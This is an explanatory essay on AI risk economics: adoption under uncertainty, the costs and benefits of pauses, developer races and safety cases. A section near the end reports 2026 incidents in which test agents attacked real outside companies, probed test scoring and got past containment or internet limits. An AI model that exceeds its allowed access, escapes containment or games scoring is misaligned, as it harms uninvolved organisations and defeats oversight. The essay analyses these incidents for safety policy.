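Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are closest to the last column, while Gans's case for adopting AI quickly is strongest when people learn by using it and can reverse its adoption. The two papers differ mainly over where evidence about AI's harms and benefits comes from, though reversibility also matters. If laboratories can supply that evidence, a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good has no reason to adopt it yet, but the same planner may adopt it to learn more if the evidence can come only from use.

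The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A chatbot may discourage students at first but give them better ways of learning later, and a short trial would show only the first effect.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, after which a government could still act. In the reversible case, the limit on μ falls from 39% to 4.6% if d rises from 4 to 40, and to about 0.05% if d is 4,000. A fatal outcome would also not be reversible, because nobody would be left to withdraw the technology.

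Small or restricted trials are a middle course. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

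A small trial helps only if it reveals much about full use. In Gans's model, using AI in 5% of the economy has a 5% chance of exposing a real harm. A trial of that size with no sign of harm would lower the probability of harm from 27% to 26%. Real trials could reveal more, because investigators can watch a few users much more closely than a government can watch the whole economy.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

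A new system might also be dangerous before anyone releases it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which builds up with time, from transition risk, which comes with each advance.

For example, suppose a level of technology carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. A civilisation that stays at that level for 100 years has about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, while passing through it in 50 years lowers the chance to about 4.9%. But if an experiment has a 1% chance of ending civilisation no matter when someone performs it, performing it sooner doesn't reduce the risk, and only cancelling it or making it safer would help.

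Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this distinction to argue that slower progress is not always safer. If today's technology carries some state risk, stopping all progress would keep that risk forever, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Faster progress reduces the total state risk if it leads to a time when the hazard rate falls towards zero. If no such time is coming, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

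Their simplest argument concerns progress in every technology at once. They acknowledge that speeding up only dangerous technologies could be disastrous if protective measures improved on a fixed schedule. Pausing work on more capable AI while continuing safety research would slow the first kind of technology but not the second, so their argument against general stagnation doesn't settle whether such a pause would help.

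### What a twelve-month pause buys

Li Gan, who is not the Joshua Gans of the adoption model, applies this distinction to AI in two preprints dated November 2026. In the first, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the hazard rate as

```
hazard per month = [ h(F) + k(F) × pace ] × e^(−S)
```

F is the capability of the most advanced system, h is the danger per month of operating it, and k is the danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. During a pause, F stops growing, so the danger from gaining capability stops, but the danger from operating the system continues. Meanwhile, researchers add to S.

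Take a hazard of 0.01 a month and let safety knowledge grow by 0.086 a month, so that each month of research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause then has two effects:

```
hazard added during the pause   = 0.01 × (1 − e^(−0.086 × 12)) / 0.086 ≈ 0.075
share of later hazard removed   = 1 − e^(−0.086 × 12)                  ≈ 64%
```

The pause adds about 0.075 to the total hazard, less than 12 × 0.01, because the growing knowledge also protects people during the pause. It removes 64% of the later hazard, so it reduces the total risk only if the later hazard exceeds about 0.12, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. If the advances still to come are less dangerous than that, the pause increases the total risk.

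This limit equals the monthly hazard divided by the monthly growth in knowledge, 0.01/0.086. It does not depend on how long the pause lasts, because a longer pause increases the harm and the benefit by the same factor. What the developer does during the pause matters more than its length. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast if the computing power freed from building better systems goes to safety research, and half as fast if all computing power goes to serving customers.

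| During the 12-month pause | Hazard added | Later hazard removed | The pause pays if later hazard exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed computing power goes to safety research | 0.048 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Safety research continues as before | 0.075 | 64% | 0.12 |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.094 | 40% | 0.23 |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 0.12 | 0% | any level: it never pays |

These rates are judgements. Gan uses 0.01 only as a round number to explain hazard rates. The 0.086 comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The project thinks that strict regulation could reduce this to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and chooses the rate that produces 40%. Because the scenario already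 assumes that the pause helps, the model's results are not evidence for it. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, a pause would be worthwhile only if the later hazard exceeded 1.16, which is a 69% chance of catastrophe.

The calculation also leaves out anything else that might change while a developer waits. Rivals may catch up. Computing power may become more plentiful, making progress faster after the pause. Safety methods developed on today's systems may not work on later ones.

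Gan examines the last possibility. If safety knowledge keeps its full value, the best time for a pause in the scenario is at the start, when the existing system is least dangerous and the most hazard lies ahead. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete by the end and research becomes three times as productive as systems improve, the best time to start is about nine months in. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%. Starting too late is a bigger mistake. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the existing system is by then so dangerous to operate.

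### A monthly ceiling on AI risk

The AI Futures Project also suggests a risk ceiling, such as 1% a month for each company. Gan studies a somewhat looser ceiling, a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies. A monthly limit can still allow a high total risk. At a constant hazard of 0.0492, the chance of catastrophe over 30 months would be 77%, slightly more than in the scenario with no regulation.

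Gan's preferred policy stays well below the ceiling most of the time. The developer spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late and puts all spare computing power into safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of service. The policy also requires safety research to be at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below 57%, no policy could stay under the ceiling and finish within a year of the original date.

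Safety knowledge can also be built up without a pause. The second preprint, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while leaving the pace of development unchanged. In Gan's calculation, making this shift mostly at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan repeats the calculation from 25% for readers who find 75% far too high, and the chance falls to 14%.

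### Rivals who share one catastrophe

A developer may agree that a pause would make everyone safer but refuse to pause because a rival will not. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) analyses two developers racing for a prize V that only the winner receives. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both developers suffer the same loss D, whoever deployed first.

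```
deploying first                 = πV − (1 − π)D − I
letting the rival deploy first  =    − (1 − π)D
difference                      = πV − I
```

The loss D lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 1,000, deploying first is worth −130 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed and each got 0. Raising D to 10,000 lowers the payoffs to −1,930 and −2,000, but the advantage of going first is still 70. Tan concludes that even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race.

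The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival will instead deploy with probability q and otherwise nobody will, waiting is worth −200q in the first example, which is better than −130 if q is below 65%. With D at 10,000, waiting is better unless the rival is at least 96.5% certain to deploy. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again when there is a reasonable chance of mutual restraint. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two countries can sustain such restraint if the harm from the catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first, but says the model describes the situation before a race has begun.

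Developers also tend to trust their own precautions more than their rivals'. If each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, each will think going first saves another 100 units, though at most one can be right.

Tan proposes making the winner share the prize or pay for damage. In Tan's example, giving the loser about 44% of the prize removes the advantage of going first. Nobody could collect legal damages after extinction, just as nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. Tan argues that liability would still discourage careless deployment, because the same carelessness could cause smaller accidents that courts can punish. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

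These models are also relevant to testing. Someone who is certain that a rival will deploy a dangerous system can justify almost any test of their own, just as someone who intends to adopt a technology regardless can justify a fatal trial.

### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to work out how the test's scoring system worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days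 earlier.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

OpenAI's test showed that the agents would go far beyond their assigned task. OpenAI could have learned much of this from a proxy experiment that used imitation companies on a network with no outside connection. The real attack is somewhat stronger evidence, because agents might behave differently if they recognised an imitation. But that is a reason to build more realistic imitations before risking harm to a company that never agreed to take part.

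OpenAI also learned that its agents could get past its containment. Less capable agents might not have found the weakness, so a test with them would have been only partly reassuring. OpenAI could have learned the same thing more safely by putting a second barrier around the first and counting any escape into the space between them as a failure. Even less of what Anthropic learned from its failures seems to have required a real target. If the fault lay in the configuration, engineers might have found it by checking the connections before starting any agent.

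The agents' interest in the scoring system also makes the tests less informative. An agent that finds out how a test awards points can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The developer then runs a dangerous test and gets a result that is hard to interpret.

These incidents were warning results, since the companies could still change what they did next. But between April and late July, outsiders heard nothing about Anthropic's breaches and might have taken the silence as a sign that such tests were safe. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn from the absence of a disaster because everyone would notice one. When accidents can go unnoticed or undisclosed, or a catastrophe can be delayed, hearing of no accidents is much weaker evidence of safety.

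### Pauses and safety cases

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

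At Gan's rate, two weeks of safety research would remove only about 4% of later hazard, so general progress in safety is a weak reason for a pause that short. A two-week pause is easier to justify if it is used to repair a known fault, which could reduce the danger much faster than research does on average.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run reached an outside service. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any operation in which they used tools. In Gan's terms, pausing training stops the danger that comes with each advance, while restricting the use of existing models reduces the danger per month. But researchers will learn less while testing is halted, unless they can replace the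 suspended tests with safer ones.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. This test result had value in the decision-theoretic sense because it changed the company's decision about whether to release the model.

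Also in September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The timing matters if further training is itself dangerous, because tests of the finished system come after the developer has taken that risk. The developer would have to predict the new system's behaviour from smaller or older systems, and that prediction may be the weakest part of the argument.

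Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments also applies here. Suppose a safety case gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe from a training run, but there is a 5% chance that the case contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times the stated figure. Halving the stated risk would hardly change the overall risk, while halving the chance of a flaw would cut it almost in half. An outside reviewer looking for mistakes could reduce the risk more than a developer adding further reassuring results of the same kind, if the reviewer can stop the run.
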